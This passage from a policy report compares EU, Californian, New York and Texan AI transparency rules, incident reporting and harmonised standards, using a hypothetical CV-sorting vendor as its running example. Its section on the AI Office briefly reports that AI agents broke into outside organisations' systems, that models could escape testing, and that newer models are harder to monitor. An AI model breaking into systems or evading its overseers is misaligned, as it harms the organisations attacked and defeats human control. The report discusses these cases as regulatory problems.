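Article 13 requires the vendor to give employers instructions for use. These must state the tool's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and how people should oversee it. The vendor must also describe the tool's performance for specific groups and give information about the training data, but only "when appropriate". A vendor would struggle to argue that reporting results by age is inappropriate for a hiring tool, but the qualification could still let it report less to employers than to the authority.

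The vendor is also a customer, because it builds on another company's language model. Article 53 of the Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give such firms enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence, and the type and origin of its training data, but not test results. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely.

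The amendment did not change Article 53 but strengthened Article 25, which covers the supply chain. The vendor and the model's developer must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The amended article expressly mentions AI models, and a company that breaches it now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 25 may help a small vendor more than Annex XII does, because the vendor can ask for the specific test results it needs. But a vendor with little bargaining power may have to accept whatever terms the developer offers.

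### Notices to people

Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains four duties. Companies must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that software can detect. Organisations that use AI to recognise people's emotions or sort them by biometric traits must tell them so. Organisations must label any deepfakes they publish, and must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

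These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment gave systems on the market by then until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. According to the law firm COBALT, the Commission has published guidelines, and companies can follow a voluntary code of practice on marking.

Under Article 50, a chatbot that interviewed the applicants in the hiring example would have to identify itself as AI, but this duty does not cover the CV-sorting tool, which never interacts with them. Article 26 requires an employer to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant who believes that the decision harmed her fundamental rights can ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither right applies before December 2027.

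The notices under Colorado's new act start almost a year earlier. Employers there must explain the tool's part in a rejection whether or not the applicant asks, which is a real advantage, because many people will not know that they can ask. (New York City already requires notices to job candidates as part of its law on bias audits.)

### Disclosure to the public

Before selling a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, the provider must register it in an EU database. The entry would give the system's purpose, a basic description of the data it uses and how it works, and the countries where it is on sale. It would also include the instructions for use, except in areas such as policing and migration. Applicants assessed by a hiring tool could therefore read the same instructions as recruiters, including any accuracy figures. The entry is probably the Act's most useful public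 disclosure for applicants, but they can look it up only if they know the tool's name.

Some systems on the Annex III list, such as software that only converts CVs to a common format, are not classed as high-risk because they do not pose a significant risk. Their providers still have to register them. The amendment removed from these entries the list of countries and the summary of why the provider thinks the system is not high-risk. The provider must still name the legal condition it relies on and keep its full reasoning for the authorities, but without the public summary, journalists have lost the easiest way to spot a weak justification. The vendor cannot use this exemption for its ranking tool, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

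Article 53 also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. Under the Commission's template of July 2025, developers list the main public and licensed datasets, give the approximate amount of each type of data, and state whether they used customers' data or AI-generated data. They also list the top 10% of the domain names they collected material from, ranked by amount of content. Smaller firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

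The summary lets a newspaper check whether a developer copied large parts of its site, but it does not identify individual articles. It also covers only the general-purpose model, so the vendor does not have to publish a summary of the 300,000 past applications it used to adjust that model.

### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the EU AI Act's duties for their models. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers that follow the Code are not legally presumed to comply with the Act, and those that do not sign it must show compliance in another way.

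| Document | Main contents | Who receives it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Design, training, data, computing power and energy use | Authorities on request; firms building on the model get some fields | Only if the developer chooses |
| Safety and Security Framework | How the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, and who is responsible | AI Office | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
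| Safety and Security Model Report | The model's risks, test results, safeguards and the reasons for releasing it | AI Office | A summary, on the same condition |

The form lists who receives each field, so a developer can see which answers it must give to customers and which only the AI Office may request. For example, the vendor of the CV-sorting tool could learn what kinds of text its language model can process, but not how much energy the training used. If the vendor needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the developer should normally reply within 14 days.

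The Safety and Security Framework covers a developer's general approach, while a Model Report applies it to one model. The developer normally sends the report to the AI Office before release and updates it when the risks change. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the part of the framework that assigns responsibility. A developer must divide four tasks among its staff and managers: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. The AI Office can then ask a named person why a safeguard failed.

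The public versions can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards, but they should still include a high-level account of the risk assessment and safeguards. The condition in the last column of the table is the weak point, because a developer can argue that publication is not "necessary" to deal with a risk. If a developer publishes no summary, readers cannot tell whether it broke its commitment or relied on that condition.

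The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act, a form of binding EU rule. The Commission must instead publish its assessment of whether such codes are adequate.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*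 reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other firms' models. These could matter as much as the formal requests. A vendor can now report a supplier that refuses to explain a model's limits, and an employee can alert the office to a misleading Model Report.

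The Commission's tone hardened after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems that summer. On 11 September, a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October, the AI Office had asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had found their voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

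In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of these accounts mentions a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

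It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The scope clause, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke (2026), covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and another paragraph excludes research and testing before release. A developer could therefore argue that the Act does not cover an unreleased model in its laboratory. That argument is weaker if the agents ran on a model the company already sold in Europe. Accepting it would also leave a large gap, because a model can attack a European hospital even if it isn't sold in Europe.

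The AI Office also relies heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The requests are a useful start, but the AI Office cannot easily detect false answers if it only reads them.

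### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most of the heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The CV-sorting vendor is far too small to be covered.

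A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website, follow it and review it at least once a year. In the framework, the developer explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control.

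The framework must also describe how the company has incorporated national standards, international standards and industry best practices, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). SB 53 does not require any particular standard, but a developer that commits in its framework to following ISO/IEC 42001 must do so, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This gives cautious companies a reason to write only that they "draw on" standards, a commitment that is much harder to breach.

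Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

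The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out that the law also protects whistleblowers. This matters because the public cannot inspect the tests behind a summary, but an employee may know that the company left out a bad result.

A separate law, AB 2013, deals with training data. The digest in California Legislature's *SB 53* describes the duty: developers of generative AI released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians must post documentation about the data they used. The law has applied since 1 January 2026 and has no revenue threshold. It asks for a high-level summary that covers, among other things:

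- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- the approximate number and types of data points;
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- when it collected them, and whether it used synthetic data.

AB 2013 probably wouldn't cover a tool that only ranked CVs, because it generates no content. It is less clear whether the law covers the vendor's feature that summarises CVs, which generates text but can be bought only by employers.

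### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to publish transparency reports.

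Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* treats the framework duties in California and New York as the same, but their wording differs slightly. California's frameworks must cover how a developer "approaches" matters such as standards and risk thresholds, while Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires New York's frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" them. A company that writes one framework for both states would be wise to meet New York's stricter wording.

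New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement with a new state office, DIGIT, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires them to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million each, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law a week after the portal opened.

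Illinois has since joined California and New York, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Its law, SB 315, starts in 2027.

### Incident reports

The rules on reporting incidents differ in what they count as an incident and in how quickly a company must report it.

| Rules | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems |
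| EU Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | DIGIT |

Under Article 73, a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If the CV-sorting tool unlawfully marked down 60 applicants because of a past illness, the vendor might therefore have to report the incident, normally within 15 days of learning of it.

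The vendor would report to a national authority. Since the 2026 amendment, a company whose high-risk system runs on its own general-purpose model generally reports to the AI Office instead, which passes the information on. This should help the AI Office notice when one model causes similar problems in several countries.

The American definitions are much narrower. Both states cover harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft or loss of control of a model if someone is killed or injured as a result. They also cover a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July reportedly injured nobody, so New York would probably require OpenAI to report a similar attack only if it met the test for deception. A law meant to give early warning should depend much less on whether someone has already been hurt.

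In New York, an incident report can be short. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires it to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Large developers in both states must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries cover dangerous models that are still inside the laboratory, a risk the EU may struggle to regulate.

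The public will see little of this information because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised annual summary. Temporary secrecy is sensible if a report describes a weakness that others could exploit, but it is less justified once the company has fixed the weakness.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws (pre-emption), but it had not done so for AI by 4 November 2026. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that no federal act yet sets general rules for private AI systems. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

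President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court could block one, for example by finding that the law interferes with interstate commerce or compels speech. Developers should therefore treat their duties under California and New York law as binding while they watch for new legislation and court rulings.

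### Where the law asks for more than the standards, and less

The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and AB 2013 requires one in California. NIST's draft default profile only recommends that a model's documentation describe its training. The legally required summaries mainly help people who own data, and neither has to cover how well the data represent the people whom a system will judge. ISO/IEC 12792 has a heading for a dataset's biases and limitations, and the AI Act requires such information in the technical documentation, but that documentation goes to authorities rather than the public.

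Annex IV requires signed reports of safety tests, and SB 53 requires published summaries of risk assessments. No standard can compel either. However, SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, while NIST's generative AI profile also covers harmful bias and threats to privacy. A developer could comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about whether its model treats older people fairly. Neither law sets a pass mark for catastrophic risk, and NIST doesn't either.

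**Incident** reports also go to officials under these laws, which set deadlines and penalties that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out. NIST's MANAGE 4.3 calls for organisations to tell affected communities about incidents and errors, so an employer that followed it would write to the 60 applicants who wrongly lost an interview. Under Article 73, the vendor could send the authority a complete report on time without any of those applicants hearing about it.

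## When following a standard counts as complying with the law

A company that follows NIST's framework or holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has to show that it obeys the law. EU law makes this easier for companies that follow a harmonised standard, which CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities must presume that whoever follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, a rule called the presumption of conformity.

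The European Commission explains in its FAQ that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose an authority suspects that the CV-sorting tool keeps inadequate logs. If the vendor designed the logs its own way, it has to show that they meet the AI Act, but if it followed a cited standard on logging, the authority has to show that they don't. The authority can still win. The presumption also covers only what the standard covers, so a cited standard on logging would not help the vendor defend the tool's accuracy.

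### From request to presumption

A harmonised standard for the AI Act goes through these steps:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards and specifies which legal requirements they should cover. For high-risk AI, it asked for ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.
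2. **Drafting.** JTC 21, the European AI committee, writes the text. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they do not draft or vote.
3. **Enquiry and vote.** National standards bodies collect public comments and vote on the draft. A second, formal vote normally follows before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. At this point it has no special legal effect.
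4. **Review.** The Commission checks the published standard against the Act. Its checklist asks, for example, whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
5. **Citation.** If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins. An annex to the standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act.

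The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after it is cited. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

### Three years of delay

The Commission sent its first request on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August. The two bodies missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament's research service.

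The drafts had problems of substance as well as timing. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of them and mainly criticised their level of technical detail, how they fitted together, and their structure and scope. These faults are serious because vendors are supposed to use the standards together. If the risk management standard and the data standard each left bias testing to the other, a vendor could follow both without ever testing for bias.

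In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, the measures allowed a draft to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote. Skipping the formal vote saves time, but it means national bodies can no longer reject the text after seeing how the drafters dealt with their comments.

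If the standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

In July 2026 the EU instead postponed the high-risk duties. The date for hiring tools moved from August 2026 to December 2027, so applicants will wait 16 months longer for the protection. Small vendors had a reasonable case for more time, because working out what the Act means by "appropriate" accuracy is expensive without a standard. But the Act never made compliance depend on standards, so vendors could have met its requirements in their own way.

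### EN 18286, the first cited standard

EN 18286:2026 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the policies and procedures it uses to make sure its AI complies with the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. A vendor that followed the standard in August therefore gained no legal presumption that it complied with the Act.

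The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. In EN 18286, "quality" means compliance with the provider's obligations under the whole Act, as Adam Leon Smith explains in his newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A hiring tool could therefore satisfy employers, which is the ordinary business sense of quality, and still fall short of the standard's definition.

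The table shows how CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft organized the subject. The draft's introduction states that the provider has to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

| Clause | Main subjects | What the CV-sorting vendor might do |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Quality management system | Legal requirements, scope, compliance strategy, documents | List every article of the Act that applies to its tool |
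| 5. Management responsibility | Quality policy, roles and authority | Give a named manager the power to stop a release |
| 6. Planning | Risks to the system's own functioning, objectives | Plan for the departure of its only bias tester |
| 7. Support | Resources, competence, communication | Train staff to answer a regulator's questions |
| 8. Product realization | Risks, design, testing, data, environmental sustainability, product documentation | Fix the tests that each version has to pass |
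| 9. Operation and control | Suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale, serious incidents | Check whether a new version of its language model changes the rankings |
| 10. Performance evaluation | Review and improvement | Find out why complaints from older applicants went unanswered |

This is closer to the vendor's product than ISO/IEC 42001 is. The Act requires the vendor to monitor its tool after sale and report serious incidents, so its quality management system needs procedures for both. The standard doesn't set different requirements for firms of different sizes, but Smith writes that the drafters tried to avoid requirements unsuitable for small ones. A company that already has a quality management system for another purpose, such as medical devices, can add the new requirements to it.

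EN 18286 leaves most of the difficult questions to the other standards. It requires procedures for managing risk and data, while the other standards are supposed to cover the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which the tool itself has to meet. For example, the vendor could show an authority its procedure for choosing accuracy tests and benefit from the presumption for that procedure, but it would still have to justify the tool's accuracy without a presumption.

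Publicity for the standard can obscure this limit. *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), an announcement on CEN-CENELEC's website, tells consumers that EN 18286 addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. The standard addresses these only at the level of the provider's procedures, so a vendor that cites it as proof of "AI Act compliance" is claiming far too much. The standard also does not cover employers' duties as deployers, such as telling applicants about the tool.

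It is also unclear whether the presumption covers Article 17. A recital in the European Commission's standardisation request describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15. But the Commission also asked for a standard on Article 17, and the Parliament's research service describes the presumption as extending to "requirements and obligations". A vendor's lawyers should still read the decision that cited the standard before relying on the standard.

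### The standards still in draft

EN 18286 was the only one of the requested standards to have reached the Official Journal by late October 2026. The others were still in development, including these three:

| Draft | Subject | Articles of the Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Issued as a draft in Slovenia in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | In development |
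| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |

The risk management standard was still a working draft in October 2025. The Slovenian standards body, SIST, issued the draft as *AI Risk Management* (2026) the following July. SIST had also issued the draft of EN 18286 during that standard's public enquiry.

EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the rest could take. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, and the Commission cited it almost a year later. If prEN 18228 takes as long from July 2026, the Commission will cite it around June 2027, less than six months before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools. That would leave vendors little time to change their tests, retrain staff and rewrite their technical files. The shortcut to publication could speed this up, although EN 18286 apparently did not use it, since its catalogue entry records a formal vote that closed in June 2026.

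A vendor should start from the published drafts and the Act's own text rather than wait for a standard to be cited, though drafts can change and give no presumption of conformity. The vendor's duties will still apply in December 2027 even if a standard arrives late or the Commission refuses to cite it.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 and the Code of Practice do not count

ISO/IEC 42001 was already available when JTC 21 began drafting EN 18286. The Commission considered whether the existing standard could serve for Article 17 and decided it could not, because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems.

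ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, and a company can apply that definition to its own objectives, such as profit. Under the AI Act, risk includes harm to people, such as the 60 applicants who lost interviews because of a past illness, even if none of them sues. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers effects on people, but its overall purpose is to help an organisation manage AI responsibly while pursuing its objectives, not to show a regulator that a product is lawful.

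Another reason, according to Smith, is that a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider. His example is selecting controls from a list, as ISO/IEC 42001 allows. If a provider could omit a control and still benefit from the presumption of conformity, it would be deciding for itself what the law required.

CEN's approval of ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 did not create a presumption that companies following it comply with the law. A European standard gives that presumption only if the Commission has requested it and cited it for the law in question. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may still save a company work, because an annex in the draft of EN 18286 matches the clauses of the two standards. But the company still has to meet the requirements of EN 18286 that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover, and the certificate does not prove that it has done so.

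The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives no presumption of conformity because the EU AI Act does not attach one to codes of practice. The Act does allow harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The largest AI developers therefore had no standard that could give them a presumption of conformity for their models.

### Texas's defence

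Texas rewards companies for following a framework in a different way. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A defendant can escape liability if it discovered the violation itself by certain means, such as testing. Another is an internal review process, provided that the defendant "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework. (Colorado has dropped a similar defence.)

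The EU presumption helps a company show that it has not broken the law, while the Texas defence excuses a company that has. Under the wording of the Texas act, following a framework is also not enough. If the CV-sorting vendor followed NIST's profile but a journalist found the violation first, the vendor could not say that its internal review had discovered it. This condition is sensible because it rewards companies for looking for violations.

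NIST's generative AI profile is an odd standard to apply to a tool that only ranks CVs, since the tool generates no content. The vendor would do better to cite NIST's main framework or ISO/IEC 42001, either of which should qualify as a recognised alternative.

"Substantial compliance" is much harder to define. Lawyers normally use the phrase to mean meeting a rule's essential requirements despite minor departures. NIST's profile contains only suggested actions, so a court cannot find the essential requirements by reading the text.

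The court could count how many of the standard's actions a vendor carried out, but this would favor a vendor that carried out 90% of them and skipped the bias tests over one that carried out half and tested thoroughly. It could instead ask whether the vendor followed the general process of setting a risk tolerance, testing against it and recording the decision. A vendor that tolerates a 25% gap between men and women would then qualify as easily as one that tolerates 5%.

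A better reading would judge compliance by the parts of the profile relevant to the violation. In a discrimination case, the court would ask whether the vendor had carried out the profile's actions on bias, whether the tests could have detected the problem, and how the vendor responded to the results. This would give "substantial" some meaning without inventing a threshold that NIST chose not to set. However, the Texas act does not tell courts to read it this way, so a company cannot know in advance how much of the profile it needs to follow.

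Courts may rarely have to decide this question, because only the attorney general can enforce the act, and he must first give a company 60 days to correct the violation. A difference in outcomes between groups is also not enough by itself to prove an intent to discriminate. If the vendor's tool accidentally marked down people with a past illness, the vendor probably wouldn't have violated this act and so wouldn't need the defence, though other discrimination laws could still apply. The defence is more likely to help a company whose reviewers found bias that an employee had deliberately built in.

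### Who writes the standards

The legal effect of harmonised standards has provoked a dispute about who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration by EU institutions. Critics argue that the AI Act's standards lack a democratic mandate. In their view, these standards have legal effect once cited and settle questions about people's rights, but unelected industry experts dominate the committee that writes them, and the public cannot see their work.

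Harmonised standards have legal effect because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that they form part of EU law. Companies may comply in other ways, but the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following a standard can in practice be the only way to show compliance. The Court's earlier judgment in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) requires the Commission to monitor the drafting of these standards in detail.

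The standards also affect rights. Anjinho wrote that CEN and CENELEC have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect safety and fundamental rights. The drafters of prEN 18228, for instance, have to address when a remaining risk to applicants is acceptable. An engineer can measure how many people over 55 lose interviews, but can't decide from engineering expertise alone what number is acceptable.

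EN 18286 contains some choices of this kind, though fewer. The October 2025 draft put the procedures for consulting interested parties about fundamental rights in an annex labelled "informative", which meant they were not requirements. That was a decision about how much influence applicants should have.

The evidence that industry dominates is less clear. In its January 2025 report, *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies. The Commission also acknowledged in 2025 that most participants came from industry. But in its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched that March. According to its results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

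These figures cannot both be right if they describe the same people in the same categories. One likely explanation is that Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, while consultants might call themselves independent in a questionnaire. The questionnaire may also have reached a different set of people. Outsiders cannot check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the platform's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

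Even if everyone agreed on a head count, it would be an imperfect measure of influence. A company can pay an expert to attend every meeting for three years, while a charity may send someone with several other jobs. The Commission's evaluation found that the work takes so long and costs so much that groups representing society find it hard to contribute.

### The replies of the Commission and the standards bodies

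The Commission replied that technical standards need industry's expertise and that companies are their main users. It also pointed to the groups that represent other interests. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, runs the working group on quality and risk management. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, also takes part.

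The EU also pays for some of this participation. It gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, the trade union confederation €366,000 and the environmental group ECOS €833,000. Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million in project grants. These sums cover their work on all standards, not only AI.

These are real safeguards against domination by a few large companies, although small businesses may share the larger ones' interest in lighter rules. National standards bodies, not these groups, cast the votes, and CEN's members include bodies from countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye.

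The Commission's strongest reply is that the drafters of the standards do not have the final say. Elected legislators wrote the Act, the Commission requests the standards and can refuse to cite them, and Parliament and the member states can object. The Commission used its power to refuse when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17.

This rebuts the claim that private bodies can make law on their own, but it leaves them considerable freedom. The Commission says it cannot interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows EU law and matches the Act's requirements. Where the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, several quite different standards could meet that requirement. An official reviewing JTC 21's standard might find no legal fault in it but never learn which alternatives the committee rejected, or which members' employers would have found those alternatives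 expensive.

Corporate Europe Observatory proposed that JTC 21 follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members have to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude experts from companies that provide AI and deprive the committee of knowledge it needs. That is a good reason not to ban such experts, but it doesn't justify hiding who they are, because JTC 21 could keep every industry expert and still publish each one's employer and, for consultants, their clients.

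### Who may read them

The Court of Justice settled part of the dispute over access on 5 March 2024. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for harmonised standards, and the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The European Commission (2024) has since acknowledged in a formal decision that people may request harmonised standards under the EU's rules on access to documents.

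Anyone should therefore now be able to request a free copy of EN 18286 from the Commission. This helps small vendors, as well as equality bodies that want to know what a vendor's procedures should contain. The October 2025 draft had no normative references (other documents needed to apply a standard), so the free copy should be usable by itself if the final text also has none. However, the ruling does not abolish copyright, and CEN and CENELEC still restrict copying and distribution.

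The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, so the right to a copy under the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. Citizens can read a standard after the Commission has accepted it, but may not be able to find out how the committee arrived at it.

The public can see some drafts. National bodies open them for comment during the enquiry, and the Greek standards body put the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's own text, on its website. But many people would not know where to look. One reader of Smith's newsletter asked whether people outside the CEN process could see the draft anywhere. CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual for AI, including a dedicated website and a newsletter on inclusiveness that had about 500 subscribers.

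They restrict what people can learn about the discussions. Their rules keep working documents among the bodies that take part, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what, or who the speakers work for, without consent. This confidentiality can make it easier for experts to depart from their employers' positions, but it also makes it easier to push those positions without anyone outside noticing.

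In refusing access, the Commission also said that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Standards bodies earn money by selling standards, and a nearly finished draft could compete with the published version. But releasing a list of the people who attended the meetings would not reduce sales of EN 18286.

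In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), Anjinho welcomed the Commission's detailed answers but found that important questions about transparency remained. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to minutes and participant lists.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she announced that she had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. Her request supports the critics' complaint that outsiders see too little. Most of the AI standards are still in draft, so JTC 21 could publish its members' affiliations before the Commission decides whether to give those standards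 legal effect.

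## Audits, tests and independent verification

A company can follow a standard on paper and still publish a false claim about its system, so outsiders need ways to check. They need a different kind of check for each of three questions: whether the company follows its process, whether the system performs as stated, and whether a published statement is true.

Suppose the CV-sorting vendor states on its website that its tool shortlists applicants over 55 at 95% of the rate for younger ones.

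| Question | Kind of check | What the checker might find |
|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor follow its process? | An audit of the management system, as for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Staff ran an age test before every release and filed the results |
| Does the tool perform as stated? | A test of the current version on new CVs | The figure is 70% |
| Is the published statement true? | A comparison of the statement with the evidence behind it | The 95% came from one employer's data, two versions ago |

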